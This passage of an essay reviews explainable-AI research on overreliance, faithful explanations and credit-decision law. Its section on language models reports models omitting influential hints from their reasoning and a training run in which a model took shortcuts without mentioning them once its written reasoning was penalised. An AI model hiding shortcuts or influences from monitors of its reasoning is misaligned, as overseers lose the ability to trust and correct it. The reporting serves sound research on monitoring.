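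Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, removed this advantage by choosing examples on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. The study had 1,626 participants and three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which either highlighted the influential words in a review or gave written reasons for an answer. Correct answers earned participants more money, and the bonus scheme for reviews gave them a reason to do better than the AI.

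On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% when the AI showed only its confidence, and 88% when it also explained its answer. Working together also helped on the other two tasks, but explanations again added no significant improvement. Explanations written by people did no better, though participants tended to rate them as more useful.

In general, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these two effects nearly cancelled out in the overall figures. Suppose a loan officer has a model that is right about 84 of every 100 applications. An explanation raises the officer's acceptance of good advice from 90% to 95%, which means about four more correct decisions. It also raises acceptance of bad advice from 40% to 65%, which means four more mistakes. The officer is about as accurate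 as before, but more of the mistakes now come from following the model. If the model is wrong mostly about people with short credit histories, they will bear most of the harm.

The book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw highlighted words did 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. People could easily spot most of its errors there without help. Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing these obvious mistakes taught participants to be wary.

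Pooled results agree with the single studies. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI's output came with an explanation made no significant difference. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) also found that people classified things more accurately with explained AI advice, but that the explanations were not the main reason.

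These averages cover very different tasks and explanations, so some explanations may still help a lot. Vaccaro and colleagues also pooled experiments from before mid-2023, and today's systems are far more capable. When a system is more accurate, people have fewer errors to catch but also get less practice at catching them.

### What human-centred researchers reply

Most of this evidence comes from researchers in human-computer interaction, who can fairly reply that satisfaction was never meant to be the only measure. Hoffman and colleagues, for example, also proposed measuring understanding and joint performance. On this view, the experiments show that many researchers are wrong to rely on satisfaction alone. That conclusion itself rests on a human-centred standard, under which an explanation fails if it doesn't help people make better decisions.

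This is a good defence of the standard, but it makes it much harder to meet. An explanation must now help people reject bad advice without making them reject good advice. Researchers have tried several ways to do this.

#### Making answers easier to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, happens partly because checking the output takes too much effort. They describe overreliance as a choice people make by weighing the effort of checking against the benefit of being right.

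Suppose a wrong loan decision costs the bank $500 and the model is wrong 10% of the time. A check that catches every mistake saves an average of $50 per decision. If the check takes $60 worth of an officer's time, a sensible officer will skip it. An explanation that reduces the cost of checking to $20 makes the check worthwhile, but if the explanation takes as long to read as the application, the officer will still skip the check. People don't do this arithmetic consciously, but the account predicts that they will respond to the same costs and benefits.

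Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether explanations reduce overreliance on AI in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, explanations did not reduce overreliance, which matches most earlier research. In harder mazes they did, because checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. Overreliance also fell when explanations were easier to check and when people were paid more for correct answers. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

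*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps a person and an AI do better together than either would alone only if it lets the person verify that the AI's answer is correct. A path drawn through a maze does this, since anyone can follow it and see whether it hits a wall. Highlighted words in a review usually don't, because the reader still has to consider the rest of the text.

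Most explanations of a loan decision pass this test only in part. A loan officer can confirm that the refused applicant uses 90% of the limit and can redo the sum, which would catch a typing error or a software fault. But the officer can't verify from a list of contributions that this applicant would have failed to repay. The same is true of predictions about bail, illness or reoffending, the cases people most often give as reasons for wanting explanations.

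#### Making people think first

A second remedy is to make people think about the problem before they can accept the answer. For example, a system can ask for the user's own decision first, or impose a short wait before it shows its advice. Psychologists call such devices cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that they reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations.

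Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the same devices also made people less willing to accept correct advice, and that people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chose between designs by customer satisfaction would therefore tend to drop the ones that worked best. The devices also take time, and a loan officer who must give an opinion on every application before seeing the model's may start entering one without much thought.

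#### Offering evidence instead of an answer

Miller proposes a larger change in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). A system that recommends an option and then justifies it leads people to judge the recommendation when they should be comparing the options. Miller would have the system give evidence for and against each option the person wants to consider, without necessarily recommending one.

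For the refused applicant, the officer might see that a record with no missed payments supports the hypothesis that the person will repay, while heavy credit use and a short history count against it. One way to measure such evidence is

weight of evidence = ln( P(fact if the hypothesis is true) / P(fact if it is false) )

If 80% of people who repay have never missed a payment, compared with 40% of people who default, a clean record has a weight of ln(0.8/0.4), or about 0.69, in favour of repayment. A fact that is equally common in both groups has a weight of zero.

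Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested a system of this kind in *Towards the New XAI*. People who saw evidence for and against each hypothesis made more accurate decisions than people who saw a recommendation with an explanation, and relied on the system less when it was wrong. But they were also slightly less likely to benefit from its help when it was right.

An earlier study by Bansal and colleagues suggests some caution. It showed one group highlighted words for both "positive" and "negative", a simple form of evidence for and against. In a pilot this seemed to reduce overreliance, but in the main experiment it did not make people significantly more accurate than highlighting one side did. The system still announced its answer, so the study did not test Miller's main idea. Also, the evidence still comes from a model, and if the model's weights are wrong, a balanced display of them will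 be wrong too, and perhaps more convincing because it looks fair.

### Language models that explain themselves

Language models make the gap between satisfying and accurate explanations harder to ignore, because they can produce a fluent reason for almost anything. Users can ask a model to justify its answer, or read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Either is easier to read than a table of Shapley values. But a model produces its explanation like any other text, by predicting what should come next, and that process doesn't guarantee that the explanation describes what determined the answer.

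Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested at Anthropic whether models' explanations mention what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so a faithful explanation should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. These figures don't measure how often models' explanations are unfaithful in ordinary use, because planted hints are unusual and newer models have replaced both of these. But they show that a model can write a sensible argument that leaves out something that changed its answer.

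*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne et al., 2026) is more favourable, concluding that models' explanations of themselves help predict what the models will do. The two findings are compatible, since an explanation can leave out one influence and still be informative about the rest.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that the usual tests of faithfulness, such as deletion tests, work on language models. A language model may give a different answer to an identical prompt, or change its answer because a comma is missing. Models have also continued to label the sentiment of a text after researchers removed every word that expressed sentiment. Asking for an explanation can change the answer too. A single test run therefore can't distinguish an unfaithful explanation from ordinary instability.

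Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which a language model's reasons often persuaded people even though its answer was wrong. They suggest that models' tendency to agree with users adds to the effect, and that a reader's expertise matters, because a doctor may see through medical jargon that impresses a patient.

They propose judging these explanations by actionability, meaning whether the explanations help people make better-informed decisions and act on them. A model might put the output of a more faithful method into plain language, set out arguments for a doctor to weigh, or present several points of view to a group. Researchers would measure results such as accuracy, workload and harmful decisions to override good advice, instead of asking whether the text resembles a human explanation.

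Herrewijnen and colleagues write that the value of such arguments doesn't lie in revealing how the model reached its conclusion, but also that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". These claims are in some tension, but both can be true if readers use the text in different ways. A doctor who reads that a rash suggests measles can examine the rash, so it doesn't matter whether the model relied on it. A refused applicant who reads that the problem was heavy borrowing will spend months repaying a card, and that effort may achieve nothing if the refusal had another cause. So a bank could let a language model write its letters, but it would have to check each stated reason against the formula.

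### Training a model to give good explanations

When explanations are unfaithful, training models to give better ones is difficult because training rewards whatever the developer measures, and plausibility is much easier to measure than faithfulness.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, studied this with image models trained to identify clothing pasted onto unrelated backgrounds. They added misleading clues to the training pictures, such as a coloured square in the corner that usually indicated the right answer. Models trained in the ordinary way relied on the square and did badly when it no longer matched the clothing. The researchers then tried rewarding models whose saliency maps highlighted the clothing.

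This kind of training improved the maps more than the models. It increased the share of the highlighting that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy without the helpful clues rose by at most 1.6 points. It also did not reliably make the maps more faithful, as measured by a variant of the deletion test. In one case, a combination of methods reduced a model's reliance on the square, but the map shifted towards the clothing more than the model's behaviour did, so the map looked better while becoming less faithful.

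Changing the pictures worked better than rewarding the maps. When Dembinsky and colleagues also trained models on pictures that showed only the clothing, accuracy rose by up to 4.8 points on average. This worked best when the misleading clue was in a separate part of the picture, and less well when it was a colour tint over the whole image, which they couldn't cut away. They used artificial pictures and fairly small models, and they note that rewarding explanations can help when the target is known to be causally right, which a human's idea of the right evidence often isn't.

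Google reported a similar problem with a language model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). In one training run, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored the run only through the written reasoning could have concluded that the penalty was working. Google gives this run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

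## What do practitioners and the law ask of an explanation?

An explanation can be meant to describe a model or to help people. Four interview studies of people who use models at work, published since 2020, suggest that which of these someone wants depends more on their job than on whether they work for a company or a university. Laws and banking guidance also differ according to who receives the explanation.

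### Who sees the explanations

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with about 50 people from about 30 organisations. The organisations that used explanations mostly gave them to their own engineers, who wanted to debug a model or check it before release. The study details eight deployments. Engineers received the explanations in five, and loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators in one each. None of the eight gave the explanation to the person the model was used to assess.

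This fits the stereotype of industry, as do the organisations' criteria for judging their explanations. All eight used a mathematical measure, such as whether the contributions of the inputs add up to the model's output. The listed criteria did not include the recipient's understanding.

However, engineers also relied on their sense of what a good explanation looks like. One organisation, which explains credit models for financial institutions, had risk analysts review Shapley values before launch to see whether the model used the features a human would use. It found that explanations from another method, LIME, did not match human intuition. Bhatt and colleagues report that organisations generally treat domain experts' judgement as the standard for a correct explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg would call this a test of plausibility. When an explanation surprises an expert, the model, the explanation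 or the expert may be wrong.

Surprises can still be useful to an engineer who investigates them. Another organisation builds software that reads drivers' facial expressions. Its detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people who raise their cheeks are often smiling. The detector could have scored well on test videos for the wrong reason.

The organisations said they hoped to explain predictions to the people affected, but held back because explanations can expose private training data and some take too long to compute while a customer waits. One insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation was too slow and often returned the same few very unusual drivers for everyone. The focus on engineers therefore partly reflects the limits of the tools at the time. Most of these organisations also belonged to the Partnership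 on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice, so they may have thought about explanations more than most.

### Explaining a model to colleagues

Communication plays a much larger role in other interviews from the same period. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies. They divide the people involved into builders, who develop the model; breakers, who look for faults in it; and consumers, who use its output. Breakers include doctors, product managers and legal auditors, and many of them know little about machine learning.

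Builders often wanted a description of the model in the strict sense. They looked for unusual cases in which it might fail, compared new versions with old ones, and tried to trace errors after launch, which might come from the model or from the data reaching it. Several distrusted the available tools for this. One had found that LIME gave very different results on each run.

But builders also had to convince other people. At banks, they worked with compliance staff, sometimes before a model existed, on a "model white paper" that explained every feature and why using it would not break the law. One participant said that interpretability "is about communication between people, not necessarily just about person and model". The head of AI at a business lender said that the bank's representatives need an explanation of a refusal so they can justify it to the customer. They also want to know what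 would turn it into an approval, since they have an interest in granting more loans. Another participant in finance said that sales staff were often more curious about a refusal than the customer was.

Hong and colleagues conclude that people in an organisation negotiate interpretability among themselves, and that researchers can't define it only by comparing one person's understanding with one model. This is convincing as an account of how people decide what they need to know, but less so if it means that the facts about the model are negotiable too. A team's agreement that a curve makes sense doesn't change the curve's shape.

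One team imposed monotonicity on its model, so it could guarantee to users that a higher grade average or law school test score would never count against anyone. This guarantee was useful because it was true of the model. The bank in the loan example could make a similar promise about missed payments, which always lower the score. A customer could understand the promise without seeing the model's weights, and a validator could confirm it from the formula.

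A few participants suggested that any explanation reassured people, because it showed the team had been careful. This resembles the diet app whose empty explanations raised trust almost as much as real ones. Another participant worried that colleagues were trusting models because other colleagues did. Because 17 of the 22 participants were data scientists or machine-learning engineers, most of what the study reports about consumers is second-hand.

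### Asking a model questions

In *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 people who used explanations in their work. Fourteen were doctors who also did research with diagnostic models, and twelve were policy researchers who studied financial decisions such as loan approvals. All had used methods such as LIME and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values. Eleven said they understood how LIME worked, and none understood the details of any other method.

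Twenty-four of the practitioners said, unprompted, that they wanted some form of dialogue with the model, and one more agreed when asked. They were frustrated by a single chart they couldn't question. Many imagined treating the model as a colleague who could explain a diagnosis and then answer a follow-up question. Miller's account of explanation as conversation predicts much the same wish.

Twenty-four of the practitioners, almost all of them, also wanted the system to report how accurate its explanations were. One complained, "I don't know anything about how correct the explanation is!" Human-centred researchers design for these people, who wanted evidence of faithfulness as well as a conversation.

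Some of their wishes may conflict. Seventeen wanted the system to choose the explanation method for them. That would save effort, but if the system didn't show which method it had chosen, a doctor could get an accurate answer to a question they hadn't asked. The study recorded what people wanted but did not test whether dialogue helped them. Language models have since made fluent conversation easy to provide, but it is still hard to get an accurate statement of how reliable an explanation is.

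### Do industry and academia define the terms differently?

The most direct comparison is in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, the 2025 study of 15 people who work on explaining language-processing systems. Its participant table lists ten people in industry and five at universities, but the text gives nine and six.

Ten of the 15 participants connected explainability with a model's output or decision, and ten connected interpretability with its inner workings. The study pools these answers, so it is unclear how each group defined the terms. Its only comparison of the definitions is a remark that practitioners used simpler and more consistent language than researchers. The sample included only five or six researchers, so two unusual answers could have produced that impression.

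The groups mostly agreed on other questions. Both wanted explanations mainly to justify a model's decisions and win users' trust, and both valued faithfulness. Participants said a useful explanation reflects what the model does and is easy to understand. Eleven of the 15 thought the methods they used fell short of their goals. Seven had worked on projects where explainability was a main requirement, five treated it as an extra feature, and three had not considered it in their projects.

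None of the four studies used a random sample, so they can't show how common each view is. They do show that people in industry use explanations both to describe models and to communicate. Someone tracing a fault needs to know what the model computed, but may need something different when a client asks whether the model is safe to use.

### Validating a model at an American bank

Lawmakers and supervisors can settle some of these questions for a company by deciding who must receive an explanation, but they have often been vague about what an explanation is. *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) reviewed policy documents from the EU, the US and the UK and found that many relied on coarse ideas of explanation. Bank supervisors have been more specific about understanding models, though their aim is to protect the bank, not to inform its customers.

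From 2011, American banks followed guidance on model risk called SR 11-7. Some of the data scientists in the study by Bhatt and colleagues worked at financial firms where every model had to pass an internal audit, and they saw explanations as a way to meet the audit's requirements. On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, which supervises national banks, also rescinds a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models.

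The new guidance divides validation into three parts. The assessment of conceptual soundness covers the model's design, assumptions and choice of data. Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what happened, such as whether borrowers repaid. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as customers and markets change. The agencies also describe "effective challenge", in which experts criticise the model and have enough independence and standing to get it changed.

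Outcomes analysis alone might not reveal the flaw in the loan formula that lets a customer with 30 years of credit history get a loan despite missing six payments. If the bank has few such customers, its overall results could look excellent, so the validator has to examine the formula's design too.

The agencies say that evaluating the theoretical construction may be important for some models, while "interpretability measures" or comparison with another model may be more practical for others. This gives banks considerable freedom. A bank could support a black box partly by showing that it performs like an established model, but the two might share a fault. Rudin would probably object that the bank should have built an interpretable model instead. The agencies take no position on that, although they say that more complex models carry more inherent risk.

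The agencies also expect people outside the validation team to understand the model. Users need a clear understanding of its limitations to use it well, and managers who question unexpected results can improve the model. A bank that buys a model may not receive its code or data, but the agencies still call it sound practice to understand the model's design and performance.

The guidance is not binding. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, though they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

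The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance would cover a neural network that the bank used to score applicants, but not a language model that it used to write the refusal letters. The agencies say the bank's own risk management should still guide how it controls the excluded tools. In April the OCC said the agencies planned to ask for public comment on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

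### Telling American applicants why

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the bank's decision. It isn't enough for a lender to reply that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. In effect, the regulation requires faithfulness, because its official commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason.

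The law requires much less understanding. The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of credit history" can be enough. The bank's letter about using 27% of the credit limit is more helpful, but the bank would probably have to add the applicant's short credit history, which also lowered the score substantially.

The commentary lets lenders choose how to identify the principal reasons. They can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose people who just pass have an average of five years of history, 35% of the limit in use and half a missed payment, which gives a score of 0.9. The two comparisons then produce different lists:

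| Compared with | Credit history | Credit use | Missed payments | Largest reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants (average score 1.4) | −1.2 | −1.0 | +0.4 | Credit history |
| Applicants who just pass (average score 0.9) | −0.6 | −1.1 | +0.4 | Credit use |

Both lists are accurate, and the order hardly matters in a letter that gives both reasons, but it matters more when a model has forty inputs. The commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, so the choice of comparison could determine which reasons the applicant sees.

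A black-box model makes the duty harder to meet, because the lender has to estimate the reasons. If two explanation methods give different answers about whether a bankruptcy counted against the applicant, as in the case Krishna and colleagues heard about, the lender can't put either answer in a letter with much confidence.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, issued two circulars on this problem. The first, in 2022, said that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use a complex algorithm. The second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), said that lenders may not rely on the checklist of common reasons in the CFPB's sample forms when those reasons do not accurately and specifically identify why they refused. The bank in the loan example, for instance, could not tick a box for insufficient income, because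 its formula doesn't use income.

Neither circular is current guidance. The bureau withdrew the first on 12 May 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) page *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), and has marked its own web page for the second as archived. The May withdrawal covered 67 guidance documents and was not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The bureau did not dispute the content of the documents, according to NCLC's summary of the withdrawal notice (2025). Lenders no longer have current bureau guidance on how Regulation B applies to AI, but they still owe applicants accurate reasons because withdrawing the guidance did not change the regulation.

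### A refused phone contract in Vienna

European law goes further on both accuracy and understanding. The leading case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer whom the courts call CK. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. When CK asked Dun & Bradstreet how the assessment worked, the company gave CK a score and said that it had weighted certain social and demographic facts equally. It claimed that a trade secret protected it from saying more. In 2019 an Austrian court found that the company had broken the law by not giving CK enough information, or at least by not adequately explaining why it couldn't.

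There was also reason to think that the information it gave CK was false. That information showed very good credit standing, but the actual assessment was that CK could not afford €10 a month.

When the city authorities declined to enforce the 2019 ruling, CK went to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which appointed an expert. The expert thought Dun & Bradstreet should disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought the company should list scores it had produced with the same rule during the six months before and after, so that CK could check this information. The Vienna court then asked the EU's highest court what the GDPR required.

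In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what makes information "meaningful" under the GDPR. Some language versions use a word closer to "useful" or "relevant", others one closer to "important", and the English and German words can also suggest that the information is easy to understand. The Court decided that these meanings complement each other, so the information has to satisfy all of them. It also applied another article of the GDPR, which requires companies to communicate in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form.

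The Court then reasoned that the information is meant to help people exercise their rights to express their view of an automated decision and to contest it, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. It concluded that the GDPR gives them a genuine right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data.

The word "actually" makes this a requirement of accuracy. A company can't meet it with a typical account of credit scoring or a reassuring story about equal weights. But the Court also held that handing over a complex mathematical formula is not enough, because the person may not be able to understand it. According to Langenbucher and Bauer's *Explaining Credit Scores*, a detailed description of every step in the process also fails.

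The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) says that people must be able to understand which of their data a company used and how. It adds that the company could tell them how far the result would have changed with different data.

So the bank could not just send the refused borrower its scoring formula, which leaves out the pass mark and the conversion from a score to a probability. A better letter would say that the bank looked only at credit history, credit use and missed payments, that a short history and heavy use lowered the score, and that using 27% of the limit would have led to approval. The bank could also include the formula for anyone who wanted to check.

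#### Who can check the explanation

If a company believes that the requested information contains a trade secret or other people's personal data, it must give the disputed material to the supervisory authority or court, which balances the interests and decides how much the person may see. The judges also ruled that a country may not have a general rule, like Austria's, that refuses access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. They did not decide CK's dispute, which went back to the court in Vienna.

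Langenbucher and Bauer, professors at Goethe University Frankfurt, doubt that the judgment helps consumers as much as it seems to. They read it as denying people access to the formula. Most people can't use a complex formula, but an expert acting for them could audit it or turn it into something they would understand. Langenbucher and Bauer also point out that a company explaining what would have changed a decision can choose from many true statements and has an interest in choosing the most flattering.

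Suppose the bank's formula also took points from everyone in one district. The bank could still truthfully write that lower credit use would have led to approval, without mentioning the district. Under the Court's ruling, this letter would be unlawful because it leaves out data the bank used. But the applicant would have no way of knowing that the district had counted. Someone with access to the model could find out in a minute by changing the address and running the model again.

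The criticism of the formula ruling may go a little too far. The Court held that a formula is not a sufficient explanation, not that nobody may see it, and an authority that receives the disputed material can order some of it disclosed. But this requires a dispute, and CK's had already lasted more than five years. Langenbucher and Bauer would prefer a neutral body, probably a public one, to inspect models and produce standard explanations on request, so that companies don't write the explanations they benefit from.

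### Decisions that people make with AI

The GDPR right in CK's case applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions in which a human decision-maker relies on an AI system's output. It lets the person affected ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation. This right covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing creditworthiness, when the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right.

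Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Since Article 86 depends on the high-risk category, anyone who wants to rely on it would need to check the amended timetable first.

The explanation has to cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. If a loan officer saw the score of −0.4, read the application and then refused it, the bank would have to explain what part the score played. The formula shows how the bank calculated the score, but not how much the officer relied on it. The officer may not know how much the score mattered, especially after months of accepting almost everything the model recommends.

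## Is explainability one requirement or two?

When a bank buys a scoring system, "the system must be explainable" is too vague for the contract. The bank's validators need an accurate account of the model, while refused applicants need something they can understand. The bank could write a single requirement that names the reader, or two requirements, one about the model and one about the reader. A single requirement might let the supplier pass with an account that readers find clear but that misdescribes the model. If there are two, the supplier might meet them with a clear account and an accurate one that contradict each other.

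### One property that depends on the audience

The two main international standards bodies chose a single definition. Their specification TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) defines explainability as whatever property of an AI system "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons" for its behaviour. It offers guidance on choosing methods and does not distinguish explainability from interpretability.

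A property can depend on something outside the object that has it, even though the word "property" suggests the model-centred view. Sugar, for example, is soluble in water but not in oil. Similarly, the same loan formula can be explainable to a validator but not to an applicant. This definition fits Liao and Varshney's claim that explainability isn't intrinsic to a model, but an engineer can still treat explainability as something to build.

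ISO/IEC list many possible audiences for an explanation, from developers and auditors to the people a system makes decisions about. A developer can change the system and so benefits from an account of its inner workings. Someone applying for a loan benefits more from an explanation that identifies something they can understand and control, as the bank's letter about using 27% of the credit limit does.

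ISO/IEC add that such an explanation "can optimize for comprehension (and control) over faithfulness" to the system's workings. Under ISO's drafting rules, "can" expresses possibility and "may" expresses permission, so this sentence describes a trade-off without approving false statements. But it doesn't limit how much faithfulness a designer may give up.

### Reasons that played no part in the decision

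A more serious problem is that ISO/IEC allow an explanation to give either a rationale or a justification as the reason for a decision. They define a rationale as the information on which a system bases its decisions, so a rationale for one decision identifies causes that affected it. A justification is information that would be sufficient to choose the decision, "without assumption on the set of causes" that had an effect.

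Suppose the bank's software first rejected everyone from one district and used the formula only for other people. The refused applicant, with two years of credit history and 90% of the limit in use, lives in that district. The bank writes that heavy borrowing and a short history put the applicant below the pass mark. Those facts are enough for a refusal under the bank's formula, so the letter contains a justification. But the justification is unfaithful, because the software rejected the applicant without using either fact. An applicant who believed the letter could repay thousands of dollars and be refused again.

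A letter that gives low income as the reason would probably not qualify. ISO/IEC define a cause as a circumstance that can lead to the decision, and income can't affect the formula's result. So their wording seems to exclude reasons the system never uses, but not reasons it uses for other people.

ISO/IEC also define a measure, behavioural accuracy, that could reveal the fault in the letter about heavy borrowing. It is how well the decisions that an explanation leads people to expect match the system's actual decisions. For this applicant they match perfectly, since the formula and the district rule both lead to a refusal. A tester would find the fault only by testing the system on an applicant from the district who borrows little.

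ISO/IEC point out that people who use AI systems often need to defend their own actions, which is a good reason to want justifications. One of their scenarios is a doctor telling a patient about a serious illness. The doctor needs medical grounds for the diagnosis, whichever facts the software used. But "explanation" in the ISO/IEC sense covers both justifications and rationales, so a bank should order rationales, because if it orders explanations it can't complain when it gets justifications.

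The published definitions are the same as those in ISO/IEC's March 2025 draft. The draft's annex on concerns and limitations has headings on over-interpretation and "excessive persuasion", so the drafters knew that explanations can mislead. But the annex sets no requirements.

### A definition with blanks to fill in

Requirements engineers, who specify what software must do, have a more detailed definition. In *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, Bohlender and Köhl (2019) define an explanation of a topic X for a group G as something that leads any representative member of G who processes it to understand X. A system is explainable to G on X if some means M can produce such an explanation. Bohlender and Köhl also distinguish the information from its representation, because the same information can appear as a map, a sentence or a log file.

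The bank can fill in the definition once for each reader:

| Part of the definition | Refused applicant | Validator |
|---|---|---|
| System (S) | The formula, the conversion to a probability and the pass mark | The same |
| Topic (X) | What would have led to approval | How the model treats any application |
| Group (G) | People the bank has refused | People who validate models for the bank |
| Representative member (A) | Reads English and understands percentages | Knows logistic regression |
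| Information (I) | At 27% credit use, with nothing else different, the probability passes 0.70 | The weights, the conversion and the pass mark |
| Representation (E) | The letter | The written formula |
| Means (M) | Staff or software that reruns the model and writes the letter | The model's developers |

The two columns have different topics and different groups, so the system could be explainable to both readers, to one or to neither.

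Bohlender and Köhl planned to add the context in which someone needs the explanation. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith included it in their 2021 definition. Context matters because a loan officer with a customer waiting may not have time for an explanation that would otherwise work well.

This definition leaves less room for false reasons than the ISO/IEC one. Bohlender and Köhl use "information" in a sense that excludes misinformation, although a representation of it can still mislead. Their example is a navigation system that sends a driver off the freeway and back on at the next junction because it received a message about an accident. The message log contains the relevant information, but an average driver couldn't read it. A symbol on the map showing the accident could be enough to explain the detour. A made-up story about roadworks would not be a faithful explanation, even if the driver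 followed it easily.

Bohlender and Köhl require only that someone or something be able to produce the explanation, so a bank that could write good letters but never sent any would still have an explainable system. They acknowledge this gap and leave it for the later version with contexts.

Bohlender and Köhl admit that much of the difficulty has shifted to the meaning of "understand". They hold that feeling one understands is not enough. In a study by Chromik and colleagues, for example, some participants overrated their understanding of a loan model. But Bohlender and Köhl also write that the members of a target group are the authority on what makes them understand. These claims conflict whenever someone wrongly believes they understand. One way to resolve the conflict is to let readers decide which question they want answered, then check their answer against the model's behaviour.

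They also warn against judging understanding by its effects alone. An engineer who is given a fix can repair a bug without understanding it. An applicant could follow the letter, cut their credit use and get the loan without knowing why it worked. Many applicants would be satisfied with that. The bank should therefore state in X whether it wants applicants to know only what to do, or also why.

### What the reader has to contribute

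Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, describe explainability as a process that ends in understanding. A person reasons about transparent insights into a system, using their background knowledge, in a particular context. In shorthand:

reasoning (transparent insights | background knowledge, context) → understanding

Sokol and Flach treat opacity as a matter of degree. Rudin counts a function as a black box if it is too complicated for any human to understand, but Sokol and Flach argue that people can understand the same system to very different extents. They borrow an example from Kulesza and colleagues' work on mental models. Someone who knows that flipping a switch turns on the light knows enough to use it. Someone who also knows that the switch closes a circuit and lets a current heat the filament can apply that knowledge to other circuits.

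The shorthand formula helps identify why an explanation failed. Suppose three people look at the bank's model and can't say how a missed payment would change an applicant's chance of approval. The first has the weights but not the function that turns a score into a probability, so the problem is transparency. The second has both but has never heard of a logarithm, so the problem is background knowledge. The third could work out the answer but doesn't try. The bank could help the first person with a fuller document and the second with a different one, but neither document would help the third.

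Sokol and Flach want researchers to judge explanations mainly by the understanding readers gain. Yet an explanation can be easy to reason about and still be false, like the rules Lakkaraju and Bastani wrote to hide a bail model's use of race. Sokol and Flach acknowledge that post-hoc methods can produce explanations that aren't true to the model. Their definition therefore works only if an "insight" has to be correct, and someone has to check its correctness against the model rather than the reader's understanding.

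### Whether anyone can check the requirement

A contract requirement is of little use if nobody can tell whether the supplier has met it. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), a paper on requirements for systems that explain themselves, builds on the relational definition. It describes explaining as a social process in which information passes back and forth until the person's need is sufficiently met, which usually takes more than one piece of information. This makes the requirement hard to check, because a tester may have no finished document to inspect and somebody has to decide what "sufficiently" means.

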